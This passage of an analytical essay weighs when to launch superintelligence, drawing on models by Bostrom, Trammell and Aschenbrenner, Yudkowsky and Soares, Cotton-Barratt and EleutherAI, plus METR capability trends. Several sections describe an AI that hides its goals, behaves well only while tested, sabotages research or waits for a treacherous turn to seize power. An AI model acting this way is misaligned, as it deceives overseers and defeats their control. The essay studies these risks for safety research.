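|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life after launch twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| All of these, and extra years worth less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

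Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the centuries after a successful launch, while a death in the next few years keeps almost its full weight. A better life after launch shortens the wait. The last row represents people who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. They wait somewhat longer but still launch at a risk of between 18% and 21% in all three cases.

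Other economic models give much more cautious answers. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a social planner weighs faster economic growth against a chance of immediate extinction. At the higher levels of risk aversion in the model, the planner accepts almost no risk. The difference probably depends on whether superintelligence offers wealth or longer life. If extra consumption is worth less and less, even enormous wealth can't make up for a serious chance of death. Centuries of extra life can justify more risk, and Bostrom notes that in earlier work by the economist Charles Jones, letting AI reduce mortality greatly increased the risk worth taking.

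The calculations behind these waits include ordinary deaths, so none of the waits is the best one for reducing existential risk. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the same safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 20% would justify waiting about 29 years instead of 8 months.

### When a month of safety work counts most

So far this section has assumed that safety work removes the same percentage of risk each year. Bostrom thinks progress will be faster just after a system capable of superintelligence first exists, because researchers can then examine the real system, run it under restrictions and use its abilities for safety research. Before that, they have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. He calls the faster progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers use up the best ideas.

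He divides the time after the system exists into four phases. In the first of his eight scenarios, the yearly reduction in risk is 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the risk is 20% when the system first exists, these rates give the following values for a month of work:

| Stage | Risk at the start of the stage | Risk removed by one month |
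|---|---|---|
| Just before the system exists (5% a year) | 20% | 0.09 points |
| First 3.6 months afterwards | 20% | 1.9 points |
| The following year | 13.9% | 0.33 points |
| The five years after that | 10.5% | 0.04 points |
| Later | 8.1% | 0.01 points |

A month just after the system exists is worth more than twenty times as much as a month just before. In this scenario the best pause is 1.3 years for a starting risk of either 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each pause ends exactly at the boundary between two phases.

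The simple formula explains why. While safety work removes 25% of the risk a year, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above about 8%. When the pace drops to 5% a year, that cutoff rises to 32%. After 1.3 years, a risk that began at 20% has fallen to 10.5%, so people should stop waiting as soon as progress slows. A risk that began at 80% is still at 42%, so they should keep waiting. The sudden change comes from the slowdown in research, not from a required level of safety.

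In the model, developers who can also choose how fast to reach the system often do best to hurry there and then pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system would normally take five years to arrive, during which safety work removes 5% of the risk a year. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to skip those five years, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years. Launch then comes about four and a half years earlier than under the best plan without hurrying.

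That plan does not minimise existential risk. It skips years of safety work, which raises the launch risk from about 9.4% to 10.5%. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the time saved avoids less than half a percentage point of other risks.

The size of the windfall is also an assumption, since the 70% and 25% rates are illustrations that no experiment supports. The advice to save the pause for late in development follows almost directly from those rates.

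Gan gives a reason to pause earlier. In his model, safety knowledge gained now protects every later system, so a late pause leaves the earlier systems without that protection.

Gan assumes that computing power quadruples each year, which makes an early pause more useful in this model. A company that normally spends half of its computing power on making AI more capable could wait a year and then follow its original schedule with only an eighth of its computing power, leaving the rest for safety work. Whether a month's pause is worth more early or late depends on how productive safety research becomes as systems improve, and how much of what researchers learn on weak systems still applies to strong ones.

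A late pause must also be feasible. According to Bostrom, a leading developer could use up its lead to take extra precautions, but leads are at present a few months at most. A lead of that length would cover the most productive phase in his model but not the full 1.3 years. Waiting also does more harm if systems close to superintelligence make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people to build biological weapons. In the first scenario, with a starting risk of 20%, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to about six and a half months if mortality doubles then.

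### Letting tests decide the date

A pause can also reveal how dangerous a system is. In Bostrom's last model, the decision-maker initially considers it equally likely that the starting risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth, the system takes a test. The decision-maker updates the seven probabilities based on the result, then chooses whether to launch or keep waiting.

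The best plan is then to follow a rule for responding to evidence instead of fixing a date in advance. In the first scenario, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's initial risk was really 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Without tests, the decision-maker would have to choose the same date in both cases.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the wait. In the scenario with a five-year approach and slow progress, they raise the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected years of good life increase in both cases. The gains are small, at most about 3.6%, partly because the tests are assumed to be infrequent and not very sensitive.

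The tests in the model are imperfect, but no AI system in it can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. If real AI systems can do that, a run of passes is weaker evidence of safety than the calculation assumes, and the early launches it justifies are more dangerous.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Most of the criticism concerns who and what the calculation leaves out. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, the researcher Jan Kulveit points out that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want to live in a world they understand, and they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Kulveit expects others to use the paper as a general argument for speed, despite its stated limits.

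Bostrom replies that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethical view, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He adds that concern for relatives can favor either waiting or hurrying, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This answers the point about families better than the point about the world ending, which he left for a separate analysis.

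Another commenter calculated how much the omission matters. Suppose people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait for selfish people is 8 months, which gives them 1,120 expected years. People willing to accept 1,008 years could wait 11 years, and by the formula the launch risk would be about 6% instead of 19%. Every launch date in the basic table becomes at least four years later. I find this the most telling of the objections because it changes only one of the model's assumptions, by an amount that many people would think modest.

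Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and criticises the paper for never mentioning consent. Bostrom had already replied to a similar complaint on LessWrong that a patient also makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the odds can inform whoever decides. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not show that anyone may act on it for everybody else.

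Another objection is that two very different offers are equally good in the simplest version of the model. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people are certain to die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it may leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answers that the 97% figure is only about when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He also thinks that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

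The same critic argues that the calculation could postpone the launch forever. If it gives a wait of three years today, it might give three years again next year, because the people alive then will also have forty years left. But a year of safety work lowers the launch risk, so the recalculated wait is two years.

Readers also asked about ways to live longer without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that these would justify a longer wait. In one of his models, with a starting risk of 50%, reducing mortality to 1 in 1,400 a year before launch lengthens the best pause in the first scenario from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. He gives no probability that such medicine will arrive, although he says in the comments that progress so far has been slow. The main tables describe a world in which only superintelligence can prevent most of the deaths.

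### Does faster progress raise or lower the total risk?

In all of these models, safety improves over time, and delay helps as long as other dangers are small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, which seems to conflict with this.

Their argument starts with state risk. Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and write it as δ(A). The total hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

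X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA

The chance of long-run survival is e^(−X), where X is the hazard added up over all time. Passing through a dangerous period twice as fast halves its contribution to X. This holds even if the hazard is rising at the time, so a speed-up that looks reckless to people living through it can still improve humanity's chances. If the future never becomes safe enough for X to be finite, however, catastrophe is certain unless a permanent speed-up makes X finite.

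They argue that later technology should be safer because richer societies will pay more for safety. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the hazard rate rises at first and then declines towards zero. In their simulation, the decline begins about 25 years from now. Faster growth brings that safer period closer, and expecting a better future can also make people more careful today.

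This depends on safety keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows. The hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as 1 + t to the power 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

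Binder's model resembles the counterexample, since its launch risk falls as calendar time passes and would be no lower if AI arrived sooner. The two approaches therefore rest on different assumptions about what makes the future safer. Delay helps if the main factor is time for research, but it prolongs the dangerous period if the main factor is wealth and better technology.

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time the transition takes, so total hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total, as when each proportional advance carries a fixed danger. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total. If ζ is one half, doubling the speed reduces the total by about 29%.

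Good policy makes speed less dangerous in this model, because a higher hazard leads people to take more precautions. Once precautions are under way, a brief speed-up lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly restrictions reduce the hazard and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, so the limit rises from 1 to 5.

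I put little weight on that higher limit when thinking about AI. It assumes that governments choose the best possible restrictions at every moment, and that one precaution can protect against several dangerous developments at once. Monitoring sewage can detect many new diseases, but a laboratory's safety equipment protects only that laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge both limitations, and say that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse their result.

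Their main result also concerns speeding up or slowing down all technology in proportion. They note that governments can often delay one technology without delaying others, and that holding back research that helps people engineer pathogens while supporting vaccines may be safer than changing the pace of both. Pausing work to make AI more capable while safety research continues is a selective delay of this kind.

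## Is there a level of capability at which the danger arrives all at once?

AI could improve at a steady pace and still become dangerous suddenly. The danger depends on what an AI system can do, but also on whether it would act against people and whether they could recover if it did. Arguments for a sharp threshold are based on the limits of testing, the incentives of a misaligned AI and how fast AI might improve itself.

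### The first AI that could take over

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky wrote that people were not on course to solve certain problems in time "on the first critical try". He and Soares explain the idea more fully in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on their book's website. If AI keeps improving, somebody will eventually build the first system, or group of systems, that could kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals. Until then, developers can test an alignment method and survive if it fails. Once AI has that power, the method has to work on the first try, because a failed test would be the catastrophe.

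Testing weaker systems helps only if the results carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares see a basic reason to doubt this, which is that a weaker system has no realistic chance of taking over, while the later one does. They compare such testing to trying out a colleague as mock dictator of a town before giving him the whole country. The trial doesn't show what he would do with an army, because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job.

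Developers could try to fool a weak AI into believing it had a chance to take over, then train it not to try. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that would see through it. An AI that has only heard about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built it and understands it in detail. Developers could also study the AI's internal workings to predict what it would do with real power, but that prediction would rest on an untested theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable.

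Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, links the critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He points out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, whatever its cause, so the inability to learn from one doesn't by itself make it likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but hardly anyone worries about it. The Moon landing also succeeded on the first attempt, after engineers had learned what they needed in safer but similar enough conditions.

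In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects that the book implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligence and everything before it. In online discussion of the book, he instead described a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and with somewhat more responsibility, so that developers would only have to carry their methods from one model to the next. If the methods were failing, he would expect harms of increasing size well before anything that could cause extinction. Barak doesn't assume that people will succeed, but he thinks that if they fail, they will have missed many chances.

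A run of successes is useful evidence, but it takes a long run to justify great confidence. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often a method fails to carry over to the next model, then sees it carry over n times in a row. A standard statistical rule puts the chance of failure next time at 1/(n + 2), which is about 8% after ten successes and 1% after ninety-eight. The rule also assumes that the next step is like the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this holds for the step where takeover becomes possible.

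Spreading power among many AI systems might prevent any one of them from gaining a decisive advantage. Carlsmith thinks this is worth working towards, but expects that people would need other advanced AIs to restrain each powerful one, for instance by defending computer networks. Those AIs might then be able to take over if they coordinated. Cutting off communication between them would help, but it wouldn't stop several from seizing power separately at around the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any scheme for AIs to police each other would have to work the first time it mattered.

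Much of the dispute is about how much people can learn beforehand. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability* argued that Yudkowsky had never denied that experiments on weaker systems teach something about alignment, only that they would teach enough. The same commenter quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects to learn "a lot" from experiments and trial and error.

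If AI development continues, there is probably a step that nobody can fully rehearse. Its danger depends on how closely the earlier steps resemble it and how well developers have studied those steps. More preparation could therefore lower the risk gradually even if all of the danger comes at that one step, as it does in Bostrom's model.

### An AI that waits for its chance

A misaligned AI might behave well until it was likely to succeed in taking over. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this a treacherous turn. Suppose an attempt would succeed with probability p, and the AI values success at 1 and failure, after which developers would retrain it or shut it down, at 0. If continuing to cooperate is worth w to the AI, including the chance of a better opportunity later, it gains from an attempt only when p is greater than w.

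If w is 0.6 and p rises from zero by one percentage point a month, the AI behaves well for five years and then turns on its developers. Its ability to take over grows gradually throughout, but its behaviour changes in a single month, and the developers could have learned almost nothing from its earlier good conduct about what it would do next.

But some AIs would have less reason to wait than others. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon with a model that has different goals gains little by waiting, so it might make an attempt even with a 10% chance of success or less. Other AIs might act early because they misjudged their chances or hid their intentions badly. If misaligned AIs differ in these ways, people should see some weak attempts before a strong one.

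How much those attempts would help depends on how people respond. Suppose ten AIs act independently, the first when its chance of success reaches 1%, the next at 2%, and so on up to 10%. The first attempt has a 99% chance of failing and giving people a warning. But if people ignore every warning, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 43%.

Barak doubts that an AI would develop hidden goals, identify with later models and wait for one of them to act, because it would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. A commenter suggested in reply that misaligned AIs might have goals so similar that they wouldn't care which of them took over, in which case an early model would lose little by waiting.

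The same commenter described a harder case, in which AIs learn to hide their intentions reliably long before they can take over. Developers could then study only AIs too weak to hide their intentions, which might differ in important ways from the AIs that can. They also couldn't tell whether a new training method had removed an AI's hidden goals or only made it better at concealing them. Research that relies on catching such AIs would therefore have to be finished before they learn to hide their intentions.

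David Johnston, who built a model of AI control for the research group EleutherAI, is more hopeful about cases where such AIs do only a small part of the work. In *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI* (2026), he argues that AIs able to sabotage only one in fifty pieces of research would struggle to stop people from discovering them. Well-behaved AIs could also search for ways hidden ones might spread, and would probably find them first because they would have far more resources. Johnston calls this plausible but not airtight, and it assumes most of the AIs are cooperative to begin with.

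When an AI attacks may not depend on its capability alone. Carlsmith notes that a war or natural disaster could make takeover more likely to succeed for many AIs at once. A visible attempt by one AI could have the same effect, since others might join in for a share of the gains or because they feared that its failure would leave them worse off. A system could therefore be safe one year and dangerous the next without becoming more capable.

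### Self-improvement as a threshold or a spectrum

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could leave little time to learn from a series of models and respond to early warnings. Suppose AI must become ten times more capable to get from hiding its intentions to escaping its developers' control, and ten times more capable again to overpower humanity. If capability doubles every year, each stage lasts about forty months. If it doubles every month, each lasts a little over three months.

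The number of generations of models matters as well as the number of months. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) treats six more generations after self-improvement takes off as an optimistic assumption, which would give developers at most six more chances to check that a method still worked. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case for extreme danger, thought that three years of work on AIs near human level would make takeover look about three times less likely.

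In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes AI self-improvement as "a broad spectrum of activities" and says people are wrong to treat it as something that either happens or doesn't. At one end, companies have used AI for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other, an AI would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei says that AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. So he still wants to draw a line somewhere on the spectrum, with a waiting period before new models can help build better ones.

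Anthropic also describes a gradual change in its own work, reporting in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing over a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The paper says that an AI able to design its own successor is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Lifland (2026) expects very rapid self-improvement but also divides it into stages. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* describes AI first automating all AI research and later nearly all white-collar work.

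A spectrum can still contain a threshold. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is 1 or more, the doublings go on forever. If r is even slightly below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a limited time in the formula, which is five years when r = 0.8. In reality, something such as a shortage of chips would stop the process first, but r = 1 still separates two very different kinds of growth.

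Whether r is slightly above or below that line would make little difference for a long time to people preparing for dangerous AI. Ten doublings would take about 115 months if r were 0.99 and about 126 months if it were 1.01. At r = 0.8 they would take 54 months, and at r = 0.5 only 24. The time available for safety work therefore shrinks gradually as r falls, even though the growth formula has a sharp dividing line.

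The same is true of Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with uranium, in which multiplying the number of neutrons by 0.99 or 1.01 each generation leads to opposite results after a thousand generations. After only ten, a thousand neutrons would have become about 904 or 1,105. Neutrons can go through a thousand generations in a fraction of a second, whereas AI companies release only a few generations of models a year. To leave people almost no time to react, self-improvement would have to be much faster than the minimum needed to cross the threshold.

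### Danger that rises and then falls

Cotton-Barratt suggests that the greatest danger lies in a middle range of capability. He uses the term "safety tax" for how much people must invest in safety, which depends on how powerful the technology is and how confident they want to be of staying safe.

He expects the tax to be low when AI is about as capable as a human. Such systems would struggle to build an independent source of power or secretly run a leading AI laboratory, because that would take enormous computing power. They could try to influence an AI company from within, but the company would have far more physical power and could search for them.

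He thinks the tax would probably be below its peak for strong superintelligence. By then, researchers helped by earlier AIs might have a general theory of how to build minds that reason safely and need little supervision. People would also know more about which technical approaches were dangerous, making it easier to agree on expensive precautions.

The risk would peak in between, with mild to moderate superintelligence. These systems could do enormous damage, and the methods for making them safe would still be immature. Automation might also speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Cotton-Barratt expects this advantage to shrink as AI gets better at judging research that has no simple measure of success.

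Even if the tax changes smoothly, a limit on how much developers will pay creates sharp boundaries between safe and dangerous levels of capability. Suppose that safety requires 5% of a developer's budget at human level, 40% at the peak and 10% at strong superintelligence. A developer willing to spend 20% would be safe at both ends but not in the middle. Research that lowered the peak to 25% would shrink the dangerous range, and lowering the peak below 20% would eliminate that range.

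This account gives a reason to prepare for a particular stage as well as a date. Cotton-Barratt favours political work now that would help countries and companies bear a high safety tax later, and speeding up uses of AI that could lower the tax or improve cooperation before the peak. He is not very confident about where the peak lies, and accepts that a new approach to AI could make earlier safety methods obsolete. People also have to survive the peak to benefit from the lower tax beyond it, so his account doesn't resolve Yudkowsky and Soares's concern about the first system that could take over.

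### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could also lose control without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how ordinary incentives could slowly erode human control, and argues that making AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors have, and a government might rely on AI for advice because it is faster and cheaper than officials. Each decision could be sensible, and each system could follow its instructions. After thirty years of such decisions, companies and governments might no longer need citizens' work or listen to their opinions.

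There would be no first critical try in such a case, and tests of each AI's behaviour might find nothing wrong. Existing systems could continue to replace people while the development of more capable AI was delayed, so the delay would help only if it also slowed this replacement or if people used the time to protect their influence.

Even if people give up influence gradually, the loss could become permanent once they no longer have enough power to reverse it, and they might not notice when that happens. Carlsmith considers the related danger of misaligned AIs seizing power separately over a long period. He thinks this is easier to prevent than many seizures within a few days, because people have time to notice each one and recover. Gradual disempowerment also allows time for correction, but there may be no obvious offence to prompt it.

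### Sharp switches in the EleutherAI model

EleutherAI (2026) built a mathematical model of whether people could keep control while AI builds more AI. The model divides the AI labour that does this building into cooperative and uncooperative parts. Labour counts as uncooperative if later, better audits would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to pass the same behaviour on to the next generation of AI.

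Cooperative AIs and people produce some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. They also find and fix misbehaviour. Uncooperative AIs reproduce their own behaviour and develop ways to avoid detection. Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour. Once human labour has become negligible, the amount of new uncooperative labour is proportional to:

(1 − s) · (k · (1 − q) + u · q)

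Here s is the share of misbehaviour that people and cooperative AIs have fixed, k is the rate of leakage, and u is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. As q rises, s falls, because fewer AIs are looking for misbehaviour and more are trying to hide it. This lets more of the new uncooperative labour survive, which raises q further.

In EleutherAI's central case, q starts at 5%, leakage is about 6% and the two kinds of labour reproduce equally well. The uncooperative share then settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. The share changes smoothly, even as AI labour overtakes human labour. EleutherAI drew many sets of assumptions at random, and 35% of them kept the share below 10%. Among those that ended above 20%, the median crossed that level about 1.4 years after AI labour overtook human labour, and the fastest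 quarter did so within about five months.

The change is smooth partly because the model assumes constant rates. EleutherAI notes that a sudden rise in leakage would cause an abrupt failure. It raised leakage to 90% to imitate *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a new generation of AI turns against its developers. Uncooperative labour had taken over almost completely by the time there was a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour. Observed misbehaviour rose temporarily, because the new uncooperative AIs needed time to develop ways of hiding.

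A small change in one of the constant rates can also produce a very different outcome. Johnston reports that raising u by 3–4% leads to full takeover, and EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an introduction for general readers, also warns that small changes could have this effect. Solving the published equations for the share at which q finally settles, with the other central values unchanged, gives:

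| Reproduction rate u | Final uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25% |
| 1.02 | 30% |
| 1.03 | 35% |
| 1.035 | 39% |
| 1.04 | 100% |

Between 1.035 and 1.04, the feedback becomes too strong for monitoring to contain, and the final share jumps from less than half to 100%. The model therefore has a sharp threshold, but it depends on how well uncooperative behaviour spreads, not directly on the level of capability.

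Near the switch, however, the process is very slow. With u at 1.04, the uncooperative share under these equations is only about 40% after AI labour has grown by a factor of a trillion trillion. Over any realistic amount of growth, a world just past the switch would look almost the same as one just short of it. The sudden jump in the table is in the end point, which no real economy would reach, though a much larger rise in u would bring takeover sooner.

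These results are also uncertain because nobody has good estimates of leakage or of how well uncooperative behaviour spreads. Almost no misbehaviour reproduces itself today, and the results depend on the assumption that it will. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end at around 1.5%. Johnston says he doesn't put much weight on the model's outputs as predictions.

In the model, slowing everything equally would postpone a loss of control without making it less likely. The model measures progress by the growth of AI labour instead of in months, and monitoring, evasion and AI development all speed up or slow down together, so a fast and a slow advance lead to the same outcome.

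The model's result depends on how much safety work people do for each doubling of AI labour. Either tripling monitoring or fixing known problems about six times as fast would keep the central case below 10%. A delay that slowed AI labour growth but not safety work would therefore still help.

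## Have AI abilities and failures so far come in jumps or gradually?

Whether AI progress seems to have come in jumps depends a good deal on how people measure it. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an AI must get every one right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task about 82% of the time.

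| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

As an AI's errors per step decline steadily, its success rate on 100-step tasks stays near zero until its reliability per step gets close to 99%, and then rises quickly. Progress is gradual by the first measure and sudden by the second, and which measure matters depends on how the AI is used. A report with 19 sound paragraphs out of 20 is still mostly useful, but an AI that gets 19 of the 20 steps of a break-in right fails if it can't retry.

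### The debate over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues started an argument about whether AI abilities come in jumps with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They collected tasks, such as three-digit arithmetic, on which small language models scored about as badly as guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

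Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced most of the jumps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps came from two all-or-nothing scores. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly.

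Later work partly restored the original claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until prediction passed a certain level, even with scores that gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that a little training on a specific task makes the jump appear in weaker models. In some cases, this let them predict the jump for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. A jump in a score therefore need not be a surprise if someone is measuring the right precursor.

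### Time horizons

The best-known current measure of AI ability does not use a single pass mark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs AI models on the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model can work alone.

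The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Progress has sped up considerably, but it has still come through repeated doublings rather than one dominant jump.

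Results on individual tasks look less smooth. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most of these tasks, the ability was either present or absent. The smooth curve comes from averaging over many tasks of different difficulty, much as averaging over unknown pass marks smooths a risk curve.

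It can be impossible to tell whether the difference between two particular models is a jump or part of the trend. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes such a case in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. Had the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached 6.4 hours, and had it doubled every 3.6 months, 8.1 hours. The twelve-hour estimate is above both figures, but its 95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes both.

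METR's time-horizon chart can also make unequal improvements look equal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with far less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

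The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

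### Work that is harder to score

Most of METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check. Its November update added some that need judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

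Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the smooth exponential trend in AI task horizons is misleading. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have published on their employees' use of AI. For September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

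Such large gaps should lower confidence in what a 27-hour horizon means for ordinary work. But an 80% requirement is itself a pass mark, and it can exaggerate a shortfall. If 15% of real assignments were impossible as given, perhaps because a file was missing, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Real work may also require things the benchmarks leave out, such as knowledge of a company's earlier decisions.

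Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This result gives little information about how far below the standard the models fell. If they are close to it, several could pass within a few months, and a chart of the number passing would show a jump.

### From under 1% to 79% in eight months

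The sharpest recent rise in a test score came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

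The first and last scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the ability came in a jump. If the score is treated as a success rate, a rise from 1% to 79% multiplies the odds of success by about 370. If the odds had doubled steadily, roughly once a month, the score would have been 16% after four months and 46% after six. Most of the gain in the score would have come in the second half of the period, even though the odds grew at a constant rate.

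A model's test score also depends on the software around it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A developer who tests a model in one set-up can therefore miss abilities that its users will find in another.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

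METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI already speeds up its own development. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR measured progress with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate for all developers' models combined was 1.4.

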